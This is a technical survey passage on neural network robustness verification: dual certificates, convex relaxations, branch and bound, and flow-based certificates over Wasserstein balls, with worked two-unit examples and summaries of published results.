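In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) describe the single backward pass as evaluating a dual problem at one point, usually not the best one, and note that the search by Dvijotham and colleagues converges to tighter bounds. How much tighter depends on the network, and in the two-unit example the bound does not improve at all. By symmetry the best multipliers are equal, τ₁ = τ₂ = −t, and the bound is −0.1 + 0.2t up to t = 2/11 and 0.3 − 2t after that.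 It peaks at t = 2/11, the slope of the straight lines, and its value there is −0.064, the same as before. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues prove that even the best multipliers give a bound no tighter than that of the linear program that encloses each ReLU between its bounds, so a longer search would not certify this image either.

### What the input set must allow

Dvijotham and colleagues assume that the input set is bounded and that linear functions can be maximised over it efficiently. The set needn't be convex and can even consist of separate points. But a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of the set's members. If the set contains only the 25 shifted copies of a digit, a certificate of this kind also has to cover every blend of those copies. The certificate may therefore fail because of a blurred image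 that isn't in the set.

The table shows how to compute the linear maximum for several sets, using the running image and the weights (0, 1, 3, 0), which give the unperturbed image a score of 1.6.

| Perturbation set | How to find the linear maximum | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball, ε = 0.1 | add ε times the sum of the absolute weights | 2.0 |
| ℓ₂ ball, ε = 0.1 | add ε times the Euclidean length of the weights | 1.92 |
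| ℓ₁ ball, ε = 0.1 | add ε times the largest absolute weight | 1.9 |
| One pixel changed to any value in [0, 1] | sort the possible gains and take the largest | 3.4 |
| Wasserstein ball, budget 0.2 | minimise D over the price λ | 2.1 |

For all three norm balls, the extra term is ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the ℓₚ norm is the ℓ_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The formula printed in the appendix of Dvijotham and colleagues leaves out both the original input and ε.

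If the attacker may change up to k entries, the verifier computes the most that each entry could add to the linear function on its own and sums the k largest gains. If the allowed set is a polytope, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, the verifier finds the maximum by solving a linear program. The Wasserstein ball is a polytope, so the same method applies.

### Graphs

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, certify neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. Each node has a list of 0/1 attributes, for example which words a paper contains, and its predicted class also depends on the attributes of nearby nodes. The attacker may flip at most q attributes at any one node and at most Q in total. The attacker cannot change the edges, a case Zügner and Günnemann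 leave for future work.

The verifier again finds the linear maximum by sorting. It keeps the q largest gains at each node, then adds up the Q largest of those that remain. Suppose flips at one node would gain 5, 4 and 3, and flips at another would gain 2 and 1, with q = 2 and Q = 3. The limit at the first node rules out the gain of 3, and the maximum is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. The dual has a multiplier for the overall limit and one for each node's limit, much like λ for transport. Here the overall multiplier is 2, the first node's is 2 and the second node's is 0. The dual bound is also 11: 3 × 2 for the overall limit, 2 × 2 for the first node's limit, and 1 because the largest gain, 5, exceeds the sum of the overall and first-node multipliers by 1.

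To get a linear program, Zügner and Günnemann let each attribute take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that this relaxation doesn't change the optimal value, because some optimal solution uses only 0 and 1. The same calculation identifies which attributes to flip. They then run the unrelaxed network on the altered graph. If the prediction changes, they have an adversarial example. If it doesn't and the lower bound is negative, the node remains undecided, as the running image does in the two-unit example.

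The method could certify only a few of the nodes in ordinarily trained networks. Training on the certificate raised that number, in some cases fourfold.

### Word substitutions

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents software that derives linear bounds automatically for almost any network architecture. The software first finds linear functions that bound the output from below and above, then minimises the lower one and maximises the upper one over the perturbation set. To certify a network against a new perturbation set, a user has to supply this second step, though the software also needs bounds for the hidden units.

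Xu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, where the attacker may replace up to δ words by listed synonyms. The network turns each word into a vector, so a linear function of the text is a sum with one term per word. They minimise this sum by dynamic programming, going through the text word by word and keeping, for each j up to δ, the lowest value so far with j words replaced. At each word, that value comes either from keeping the word or from using the synonym that lowers the sum most and counting one more replacement. Because the words contribute separately, sorting the largest possible reduction for each word and taking the top δ would give the same minimum.

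A Transformer, a network architecture common in language processing, had 82.0% accuracy after ordinary training. For this network, the method certified 65.0% of the test sentences against one substitution and 38.7% against six. Interval bounds, which pass a separate lower and upper limit for each number through the network, certified 0.6% in both cases. For an LSTM, another common architecture, no method certified more than 0.6% without special training.

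Training for certification closed most of that gap. A Transformer trained with interval bounds against a single substitution reached a certified accuracy of 76.9% at every limit from one word to six, probably because each word has its own interval, wide enough for all its synonyms, so the bounds no longer depend on how many words change together. When Xu and colleagues instead trained with a backward pass and a schedule aimed at small numbers of substitutions, certified accuracy fell from 77.0% at one word to 73.9% at six.

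## Bounding the hidden units, where the certificate becomes loose

Wong and colleagues derived the linear problem that a dual certificate needs, but they also argued that such certificates would fail on a Wasserstein ball. The certificates they had in mind bound the hidden units by giving each pixel a lower and an upper limit and passing these intervals through the network. In a Wasserstein ball, a small budget can empty or fill any single pixel, so the intervals carry almost no information about which images the ball contains. They considered this a fundamental obstacle and left open whether an efficient verifier could work without intervals.

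### Every pixel gets the whole budget

Suppose a 10 × 10 image has intensity 0.01 in every pixel, so its total is 1, and the attacker has a budget of 0.1 in city-block distance. Emptying one pixel into a neighbour costs 0.01, a tenth of the budget. To fill an interior pixel, the attacker can take 0.01 from each of its four neighbours, at a cost of 0.04, and spend the other 0.06 on bringing 0.03 from pixels two steps away. The pixel then holds 0.08, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.08. (With Euclidean cost the upper end is about 0.09.)

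An interval verifier treats these ranges as independent. Its bounds must cover an entirely black image and one with every pixel at its upper limit, which would have a total intensity of about 7.8, even though every image in the ball has a total intensity of exactly 1.

On real digits the intervals are just as uninformative. At radius 0.1, the attacker has a budget of about 10 on a typical MNIST digit. Filling a black pixel next to the ink uses about 1 of that budget, and so does emptying a white pixel beside a black one. Almost every pixel near the digit can therefore take any value from 0 to 1.

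For example, suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 on the white squares and −1 on the black squares of a chessboard laid over the 10 × 10 image. Its input is 0 for the original image. The table compares the highest input that the intervals allow with the linear maximum over the set.

| Perturbation set | Interval of an interior pixel | Maximum from intervals | Linear maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
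| ℓ∞ ball, ε = 0.002 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wasserstein ball, budget 0.1 | 0 to 0.08 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| ℓ₁ ball, ε = 0.2, no negative pixels | 0 to 0.21 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| One pixel changed to any value in [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 50 | 0.99 |

Intervals describe the ℓ∞ ball exactly, because each pixel in it can change independently. They fail for the other three sets, where all pixels share one budget. Wong and colleagues also expected this, and named ℓ₀ attacks (which limit how many pixels change) and ℓ₁ attacks as other cases with the same obstacle.

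### Hidden-unit bounds without pixel intervals

The last column of the table also shows how to avoid the obstacle. We can bound each first-layer unit exactly, without pixel intervals, by maximizing and minimizing a linear function over the ball, as in the derivation of the certificate. For an ℓ∞ ball, intervals give the same bounds, which may be why the distinction attracted little attention while most certificates concerned ℓ∞ balls.

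For deeper units, the dual certificate uses the input set only in its last step, which *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) calls "concretization". When the input set is a Wasserstein ball, this step again maximizes a linear function over the ball.

The general theory doesn't require intervals either. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that the input set is convex. De Palma and colleagues assume only that linear functions are easy to optimise over it. They solve the two problems for each hidden unit in parallel, several hundred at a time on one graphics card, but warn that computing these bounds can still easily become the bottleneck because a network has far more hidden units than outputs. Verifiers therefore usually compute them with a fast backward pass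 and use the slower optimisation only for the output.

Certificates for related sets already work this way. Xu and colleagues tested word substitutions with a budget shared across all words, and the backward pass worked on a normally trained Transformer for which intervals certified almost nothing. For the Wasserstein ball itself, Levine and Feizi avoided hidden-unit bounds by adding random noise. Wegel and colleagues later rewrote the problem in flow coordinates and obtained non-zero certified radii from hidden-unit bounds on a three-layer MNIST network.

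The obstacle as Wong and colleagues stated it therefore applies to interval propagation but not to dual certificates in general. A weaker form still applies to convolutional networks. The first-layer filters in their MNIST network each cover 4 × 4 pixels. A budget of 10 is enough to clear or rearrange most of the ink under any one filter position, so even the exact bounds on a first-layer unit can be nearly as wide as its range over all images. The budget allows this at only a few of the 196 positions at once, but bounding each unit separately does not account for that limit.

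### Four bounds on the two-unit network

The toy two-unit network from the derivation of the certificate shows how much each simplification loses. The input image is (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the budget is 0.2, and the hidden inputs are h₁ = z₂ + 3z₃ − 1.9 and h₂ = 3z₂ + z₃ − 1.9. The margin is 0.3 minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, so a proof must show that the sum stays below 0.3. The figures below come from hand calculation, not from a published experiment.

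| Method | What the attacker may do | Bound on the summed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | choose one image in the ball | 0.2 |
| Dual certificate | choose one image, with straight lines in place of the ReLUs | 0.364 |
| Separate unit bounds | choose a different image for each unit | 0.4 |
| Pixel intervals | spend the whole budget on each pixel | 1.0 |

With the whole budget, the attacker can set either middle pixel to any value from 0.2 to 0.6. The interval verifier allows both to reach 0.6 at once, although they would then sum to 1.2 and the whole image has a total of only 1. Each hidden input could then be as high as 0.6 + 3 × 0.6 − 1.9 = 0.5, which gives the bound of 1.0.

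Linear maximisation provides most of the improvement by lowering each unit's upper bound from 0.5 to 0.2. But h₁ reaches 0.2 at the image (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0), while h₂ reaches it at the mirror image, (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and making both changes would exceed the allowed perturbation. The certificate accounts for this only partly, because its final step optimises over a single image but uses straight lines based on bounds computed separately for each unit.

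### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

The tightest convex region around the graph of a ReLU between its two bounds is a triangle. Its lower sides are zero and the unit's input, and its upper side is the straight line the certificate uses. Salman and colleagues prove that replacing each unit by its triangle and solving the resulting linear program gives the best bound available to a large class of verifiers, including the certificates of Wong and Kolter and of Dvijotham and colleagues. In the two-unit network, the hidden-unit bounds are exact and the maximum depends only on the upper sides of the triangles. The limit for the whole class is therefore 0.364, so choosing different straight lines cannot make the proof succeed.

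To test whether this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly for every hidden unit and then for the output, using 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. These are some of their results, converted from error rates, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and perturbations in ℓ∞ balls.

| Training | ε | Attacked accuracy | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best one-unit relaxation | Certified by backward pass |
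|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 84.1% | 65.6% | 38.4% | 28.7% |
| On the dual certificate | 0.1 | 86.6% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.7% |

For the first two networks, the relaxation certified about 10 percentage points more than a single backward pass, but 17 to 27 points less than the exact solver. The true gap may be larger, because the exact solver reached its one-hour limit on some images. For the network trained on the certificate, the solver finished every image, and the gap was less than 3 points.

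Salman and colleagues list several possible causes of the looseness. Each unit's triangle depends only on that unit's bounds, so it ignores correlations between units in the same layer. Loose bounds in early layers also loosen the bounds in later layers, and every undecided unit adds some error. The two-unit network has no later layers, so only the ignored correlations and the undecided units matter there.

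No one appears to have repeated this experiment on a Wasserstein ball. The loss from ignoring correlations may well be larger there, because pushing one unit to its limit leaves the attacker less budget for the others. In an ℓ∞ ball, changing one pixel doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the rest.

### Bounding several units together

The two-unit network needs only one more linear maximum, that of h₁ + h₂, which is 0.2. Together with the separate bounds, this limits the sum of the two outputs to 0.2. The constraint removes the false solution in which each unit outputs 0.182, and the bound becomes exact. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, and a relaxation that bounds a group of units together is called a joint, or multi-neuron, relaxation.

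This works only if the verifier has more information than each unit's separate range. If it has only the constraint that both inputs lie in [−0.9, 0.2], they could both be 0.2, and even the best joint relaxation can't give a bound below 0.4. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the extra information by enclosing each layer's possible values in a polytope, which it uses to tighten the next layer's bounds by linear programming. More faces give a tighter enclosure but take more computation. In the example, the only face that matters is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.2.

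*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) replaces the boxes in the Lagrangian certificate with zonotopes. A zonotope is a sum of line segments, and it can represent dependence between units while keeping linear maximisation fast. The ReLU terms are harder, so the method splits the units into small groups, often pairs, and solves each group exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks it gave tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation in less time. A Wasserstein ball is not generally a zonotope, so a verifier would have to enclose it in one first. For a pair of first-layer units, however, zonotopes are unnecessary, because a few linear maxima in different directions give a polygon that contains all their joint values.

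*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) also passes the limit while still handling one unit at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, instead of treating that sum as a single number between two bounds. The resulting fast algorithm did better than the best triangle relaxation in the paper's experiments. But the relaxation's inequalities assume that the unit's inputs lie in a box, so they suit deeper layers but would reintroduce the pixel intervals in the first layer.

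Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint relaxations also have a limit. Bounding all units together over the exact input polytope leaves no error in a network with one hidden layer, but with more layers an error can remain however many units the relaxation groups within each layer. In their example, the first hidden layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never the midpoint, (1, 1). The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose minimum over the outputs the first layer can produce is 1. A convex relaxation has to include the midpoint, where the value is 0.

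Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that it persists even when the relaxation spans any fixed number of layers. Joint relaxations become complete if the verifier splits the input set into suitable smaller polytopes, or if it adds ReLU units to the network without changing its function. When splitting, joint relaxations need fewer polytopes than one-unit relaxations do.

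### Splitting into cases and clipping

Branch and bound divides the problem until the relaxation is tight enough. A common way to divide it is to pick an undecided unit and treat the cases "on" and "off" separately, since the unit is linear in each.

In the two-unit network, one split on the sign of h₁ is enough. If h₁ ≤ 0, the first unit outputs zero and the second at most 0.2, so their sum is at most 0.2. If h₁ ≥ 0, the first unit outputs h₁, and only the second needs a straight-line upper bound. The sum is then at most h₁ + (2/11)(h₂ + 0.9), whose maximum over the ball is 0.291. Both bounds are below 0.3, which proves the image robust.

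In a large network the number of cases can grow exponentially, so a verifier must bound each one quickly. De Palma and colleagues combined fast dual bounds with a better rule for choosing which unit to split, and cut average verification time by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers. Most such verifiers compute the hidden-unit bounds only once, before the first split, because recomputing them for every case takes too long.

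*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) quickly updates hidden-unit bounds after each split. A split adds an exact or approximate linear constraint on the input, which the method uses to tighten bounds throughout the network. For a box of inputs and one constraint, the dual has a single unknown and can be solved exactly by sorting its breakpoints. With several constraints, the method optimises one multiplier at a time. In one comparison this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a standard linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy. On some benchmarks, clipping removed up to 96% of the cases.

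The same idea works for a Wasserstein ball, although the published method assumes a box. To bound a linear function a·z over images that also satisfy g·z + h ≤ 0, choose any multiplier β ≥ 0 and any price λ ≥ 0. Then

a·z ≤ −βh + λδ + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ (aⱼ − βgⱼ − λCᵢⱼ).

This is the earlier dual bound with altered weights and one extra multiplier. It is still jointly convex in the two multipliers, and its minimum is exact. When h₁ ≥ 0, setting β = 0.2 and λ = 1.6 lowers the upper limit on h₂ from 0.2 to 0.12. A similar calculation raises the lower limit on h₂ from −0.9 to −0.733. With these limits, the bound on the summed outputs falls from 0.291 to 0.247.

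To use the published software unchanged, one could also approximate the ball by a box with extra constraints. If the weights c have slopes of at most 1, then Σⱼ cⱼ(zⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ δ for every image z in the ball. A verifier could start from the pixel intervals and add some of these inequalities. The resulting set contains the ball, so a proof for the set would also hold for the ball, but it is unknown how many inequalities a useful bound requires.

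### Exact optimisation at the last step only

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) handles inputs that lie in a polytope or a union of polytopes. An existing verifier computes a linear bound on the output over a surrounding box, and linear programming then optimises that bound exactly over the true set. In a spacecraft docking problem, the box gave an upper bound of 23.1 on a quantity that had to stay negative, while the exact set gave −0.82. On the hardest region tested, the method reduced branching by a factor of 47.

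Optimising the final bound exactly would probably help much less with images, because the hidden-unit bounds still come from the box, which for a Wasserstein ball means pixel intervals. In the two-unit network, these intervals put both hidden inputs in [−1.1, 0.5], and exact optimisation then gives a final bound of 0.75. That is better than 1.0 but far worse than the 0.364 that a verifier gets by using the true ball for the hidden units too.

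Yarbrough and colleagues justify stopping at the last step partly by citing Salman and colleagues' finding that tighter hidden-unit bounds bring little improvement. But Salman and colleagues compared two ways of computing those bounds over the same ℓ∞ ball, which a box describes exactly. Their result doesn't show that a verifier can safely replace a Wasserstein ball with a box.

Several of these methods would accept a Wasserstein ball with little or no change, yet published tests on one are almost entirely missing:

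| Method | Input set in the published version | Run on a Wasserstein ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Best one-unit relaxation, Salman and colleagues | any convex set | none found |
| Joint relaxation, Mao and colleagues | any convex polytope | none found |
| Zonotopes, Jordan and colleagues | box | none found |
| Branch and bound, De Palma and colleagues | any set with easy linear optimisation | none found |
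| Clipping, Zhou and colleagues | box with linear constraints | none found |
| Exact last step, Yarbrough and colleagues | union of polytopes | none found |
| Existing ℓ₁ or polytope verifiers on flows, Wegel and colleagues | flows within an ℓ₁ ball or polytope | yes, on 100 MNIST images |

### Why no method is fast on every network

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most on the order of nᵈ linear pieces, and d is 784 for an MNIST image. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption, checking every piece is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

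These results let the input be any real vector, but the difficulty carries over to Wasserstein balls by a short argument. Consider the function

g(v) = Σᵢ max(aᵢ·v, 0) − Σⱼ max(bⱼ·v, 0).

Deciding whether g is positive anywhere is equivalent to deciding whether one zonotope fails to fit inside another, which is NP-hard. Halving v halves g(v), so if g is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to zero. Let v be the change to every pixel except the last, and let the last pixel change by whatever amount keeps the total fixed. If no pixel of the image is fully black or fully white, every small enough change of this kind lies in the Wasserstein ball, whatever the ball's radius. A fast complete verifier for one-hidden-layer networks over Wasserstein balls would therefore also solve the zonotope problem.

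Joint relaxations have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Jordan and colleagues prove that optimising a sum of linear and ReLU terms over a zonotope is NP-hard, so they divide the units into small groups.

Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out fast proofs for particular networks. Salman and colleagues found that the exact solver finished on every image for the networks trained on the dual certificate. No one appears to have trained a network on such a certificate for a Wasserstein ball.

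## Rewriting the problem as flows between neighbouring pixels

A transport plan has an entry for every pair of pixels, however far apart. Under city-block cost, almost all of these entries are unnecessary, because a long move costs the same as a chain of one-pixel steps. Ling and Okada used this equivalence to compute Wasserstein distances faster in *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007). Wegel and colleagues later used it to turn certification over a Wasserstein ball into certification over an ℓ₁ ball, for which verifiers already exist.

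### From transport plans to flows

Ling and Okada keep only the amounts that pass between each pixel and its neighbours above, below, left and right. With N pixels there are at most 4N such amounts, while a plan has N² entries. A 28 × 28 image needs 3,024 amounts.

They prove that the flow problem has the same minimum cost as the original by converting plans into flows and flows into plans. To turn a plan into flows, they send each long move along its row and then along its column, which leaves the total cost unchanged. To turn flows back into a plan, they find a pixel that both receives and sends intensity, and replace the two moves with one direct move, which costs no more by the triangle inequality.

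The argument fails for Euclidean cost, where a diagonal move is shorter than the two steps that replace it. All the certificates below are therefore for city-block balls, and their radii must be divided by √2 to hold for Euclidean cost.

Levine and Feizi merge the two directions between neighbours into one signed number, the net flow, which leaves 1,512 numbers for a 28 × 28 image. A positive number means that intensity moves right or down, and a negative one means left or up. Let v be the list of net flows and A the matrix that adds each flow to the pixel it enters and subtracts it from the pixel it leaves. Their lemma is then

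W(x, z) = the smallest ‖v‖₁ among all v with x + Av = z.

In a single row of pixels, only one flow v turns x into z. Its value at each border is the running total of x up to that border minus the running total of z. For the example image x = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and z = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), this gives v = (0, 0.1, 0.1), whose ℓ₁ norm is the distance of 0.2 found earlier.

The lemma takes a minimum because, in two dimensions, many flows produce the same image. Sending intensity around a square of four pixels leaves the image unchanged, and a 28 × 28 image has 729 independent loops of this kind.

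Flows between neighbouring pixels allow long moves, unlike the 5 × 5 transport windows that attackers use. Such a window rules out the earlier change from (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6) to (0.3, 0, 0, 0.7), but the flow (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) produces it. A black pixel can pass on whatever it receives because only the final image matters.

### Folding the flows into the first layer

The map from flows to images, z = x + Av, is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. Wegel and colleagues combine it with the network's first layer, which is also affine:

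M₁z + b₁ = (M₁A)v + (M₁x + b₁)

The result is an ordinary network that takes flows as input and gives the same outputs. Its first-layer weight for a flow from pixel i to pixel j is the original weight at j minus the original weight at i. In a convolutional network it is probably simpler to leave A as a separate linear layer in front, since each column of A has only two non-zero entries.

By the lemma, every image within Wasserstein budget δ comes from at least one v with ‖v‖₁ ≤ δ. So if no such v changes the new network's decision, no image within the budget changes the original network's decision. This is the basic certificate, and any ℓ₁ verifier can compute it.

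In the two-unit network used earlier, the first hidden unit has weights (0, 1, 3, 0) and bias −1.9. In flow coordinates, the two hidden inputs become

h₁ = v₁ + 2v₂ − 3v₃ − 0.3 and h₂ = 3v₁ − 2v₂ − v₃ − 0.3.

A linear function over an ℓ₁ ball reaches its maximum when the whole budget goes to the largest coefficient. With a budget of 0.2, h₁ is at most 0.2 × 3 − 0.3 = 0.3. The largest coefficient is the greatest difference in weight between neighbouring pixels, which is also the largest slope under city-block cost. For a linear function, the basic certificate therefore gives the same bound as the largest-slope method.

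### Excluding negative pixels

The exact upper limit on h₁ is 0.2, as the linear maximum showed. The basic bound is higher because it allows v₃ = −0.2, which moves 0.2 of intensity out of pixel 4. That pixel holds only 0.1, so the result is (0.1, 0.4, 0.6, −0.1), which is not a valid image because it has a negative intensity.

The refined certificate adds the condition x + Av ≥ 0, which excludes flows that make any pixel negative. The total intensity needs no condition, because every flow leaves one pixel and enters another. The permitted flows now form a polytope instead of an ℓ₁ ball, and maximising h₁ over this polytope gives the correct 0.2. A verifier can add the upper limit on pixel values in the same way, by requiring x + Av ≤ 1.

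Wegel and colleagues prove that the refined certificate is exact if the verifier is complete for polytopes. The basic certificate may be inexact even with a complete verifier, because the verifier may find an adversarial flow that corresponds to no real image. The hand-calculated figures in the table show both effects on the two-unit network, where a proof must establish that the sum of the two ReLU outputs stays below 0.3.

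| Certificate | Verifier | Bound on the sum at budget 0.2 | Certifies budgets below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | straight lines for the ReLUs | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Refined | straight lines for the ReLUs | 0.364 | about 0.183 |
| Basic | complete | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Refined | complete | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The refined certificate with straight lines gives 0.364, the same bound as the dual certificate computed directly on pixels. The two bounds agree for any backward-pass verifier, provided both use the same lines and cost, because the verifier's last step maximises a linear function over the ball, and minimising D(λ) with city-block cost already gives that maximum exactly. For such verifiers, flows mainly let us reuse software written for ℓ₁ balls. Flows help more with verifiers that need the input set written out as linear inequalities, because a full transport plan would add hundreds of thousands of variables.

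For a linear classifier, the basic radius is the margin divided by the largest coefficient. Wegel and colleagues compare it with the refined radius, which requires solving a linear program, and in their example the refined radius is about 1.6 times as large. In that example too, the nearest adversarial example under the basic certificate isn't a valid image. In the running example, suppose an error occurs once the score for the weights (0, 1, 3, 0) reaches 2.15. The refined radius is then 0.225, about 1.2 times the basic one. The ratio is likely to vary a lot with the image, and MNIST digits have many black pixels from which the basic certificate wrongly allows intensity to flow.

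### Evidence on a three-layer network

For their network experiments, Wegel and colleagues used FROWN, an incomplete verifier that Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) describe in *Fastened CROWN*. It makes a backward pass like that of Wong and Kolter, but it also searches for better straight lines. FROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines by gradient steps, and each hidden unit whose bounds it computes can have its own choice of lines in the layers below. (The two-unit network would gain nothing from this, since its bound uses only upper lines.)

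The test covered 100 MNIST images and one three-layer fully connected network. At a similar accuracy of around 98%, the certified radii were about four times those of Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the flows. The smoothed classifiers near that accuracy have median certified radii of 0.010 to 0.013, so a factor of four suggests a radius of roughly 0.04 to 0.05.

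The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain because the radii may have been compared in different units. Levine and Feizi divide their radii by √2 before reporting them, whereas the flow method gives city-block radii. If the reported values were compared with unconverted flow radii, the advantage shrinks from a factor of about 4 to about 2.8.

An advantage of this kind is plausible on small networks. On an MNIST network with five layers of 20 units, Lyu and colleagues certify an average ℓ₁ radius of 4.08 in ordinary pixel coordinates. Since an image within Wasserstein budget δ differs from the original by at most 2δ in ℓ₁ norm, this covers a budget of 2.04. For a digit with a total intensity of 100, that is a radius of about 0.02, already more than the smoothed median. (This assumes that the reported average covers all rival classes, not just one target class.)

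Wegel and colleagues don't claim that their guarantees are better in general, because FROWN scales very badly with depth, while the smoothing guarantee doesn't depend on the architecture. Lyu and colleagues found that, for ℓ₁ balls on MNIST, FROWN took 1.7 seconds per image with five layers of 20 units and 35.5 seconds with twenty such layers. The average certified radius was also smaller on the deeper network, 3.11 instead of 4.08, though the two networks may differ in true robustness. Solving the relaxation with a linear programming solver is even slower. With five layers of 100 units, the solver gave no ℓ₁ result within 6,000 seconds, while FROWN took 13 seconds.

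The formulas Lyu and colleagues publish are for norm balls. Getting a refined certificate from FROWN requires replacing the last step, which looks up the largest coefficient, with a linear program or D(λ).

### The reference image

Wegel and colleagues measure flows from a fixed reference image R rather than from the image under test, x. They find a flow v_x that turns R into x and certify an ℓ₁ ball around v_x. They tried six references: two of random noise, two with all the intensity in one pixel, and two MNIST digits. The average certified radius barely changed between references, but the radius for individual images sometimes changed considerably. Taking the largest of the six radii for each image improved the results substantially.

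Algebraically, the choice of reference should make no difference. The first layer receives R + Av, and writing v = v_x + u gives R + Av_x + Au = x + Au, which no longer contains R. The flow u ranges over the same ℓ₁ ball for every R, and the condition that no pixel is negative becomes x + Au ≥ 0, which doesn't contain R either. Changing the reference only shifts the set of flows, and that shift doesn't affect the closed-form bound in FROWN.

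The differences must therefore come from how the verifier ran, perhaps from a slope search that stopped at different points, or from rounding. Taking the best of several valid certificates is still legitimate. But restarting the search from several sets of slopes would get the same benefit more directly, and using x itself as the reference avoids solving a transport problem for every image.

### Larger images and colour

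The number of flows grows in proportion to the number of pixels and is nearly twice as large. A CIFAR-10 image needs 5,952 flows, 1,984 for each of its three colour channels. Wegel and colleagues work with greyscale images and say that their results carry over to colour only in part.

The extra coordinates don't loosen the certificate, because flows that differ only by a loop give the same image and so the same output. But they add work, especially for a verifier that splits the input set into smaller pieces, because it could make many splits along directions that don't change the image.

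### The ℓ₁ ball has its own gap

Flow coordinates remove the need for pixel intervals, but the verifier still bounds the hidden units separately. In the basic certificate for the two-unit network, each hidden input can reach 0.3, but h₁ does so only if the attacker puts the whole budget into v₃, and h₂ only if it all goes into v₁. The straight lines don't fully account for this conflict, so they give 0.5, while the true maximum over the same flows is 0.3.

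*Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives a tighter relaxation for ℓ₁ balls. The ball has two corners per coordinate, and at each corner the attacker spends the whole budget on one coordinate in one direction. Any point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners and the centre. Because the ReLU is convex, its output at that point is at most the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners and the centre. Adding this one inequality gives the tightest convex relaxation of a single first-layer unit.

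In the two-unit network, the first unit outputs 0.3 at the corner v₃ = −0.2, 0.1 at v₂ = 0.2, and zero at the centre and every other corner. The second unit outputs 0.3 at v₁ = 0.2 and 0.1 at v₂ = −0.2. The outputs sum to at most 0.3 at any corner, so the bound falls from 0.5 to 0.3, which is the exact value for the basic set. This bound certifies budgets below 0.2, compared with 0.183 for the refined certificate with straight lines. The formula doesn't apply directly to the refined set, because cutting off the negative pixels creates many new corners. A user would therefore have to choose between a better relaxation and a more accurate set, and it is unknown which matters more on a real network.

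Singh and colleagues tested their method on networks trained against ℓ₁ attacks, using ordinary pixel coordinates. On MNIST at ℓ₁ radius 0.35, it raised certified accuracy from 31.0% to 44.6% in the same 0.04 seconds per image. Solving the relaxation exactly with commercial software gave 45.2% and took 72 seconds. Attacked accuracy was 98.2%, so more than half of the test images remained undecided. On a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 17.9% to 28.8%, and attacked accuracy was 77.0%. A flow certificate that relies on such a verifier is likely to have a similar gap between attacked and certified accuracy.

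Euclidean (ℓ₂) balls have the same problem, and the improvements there have been larger. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, trace the looseness to verifiers that build their straight-line bounds for a box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball. With bounds built for the ball itself, certified accuracy on a large CIFAR-10 network rose from 2.5% to 63.5%. This method could be applied to flows by enclosing their ℓ₁ ball in an ℓ₂ ball, but the certificates would probably be much weaker. In the linear example by Wegel and colleagues, an ℓ₂ certificate on flows was about ten times worse.

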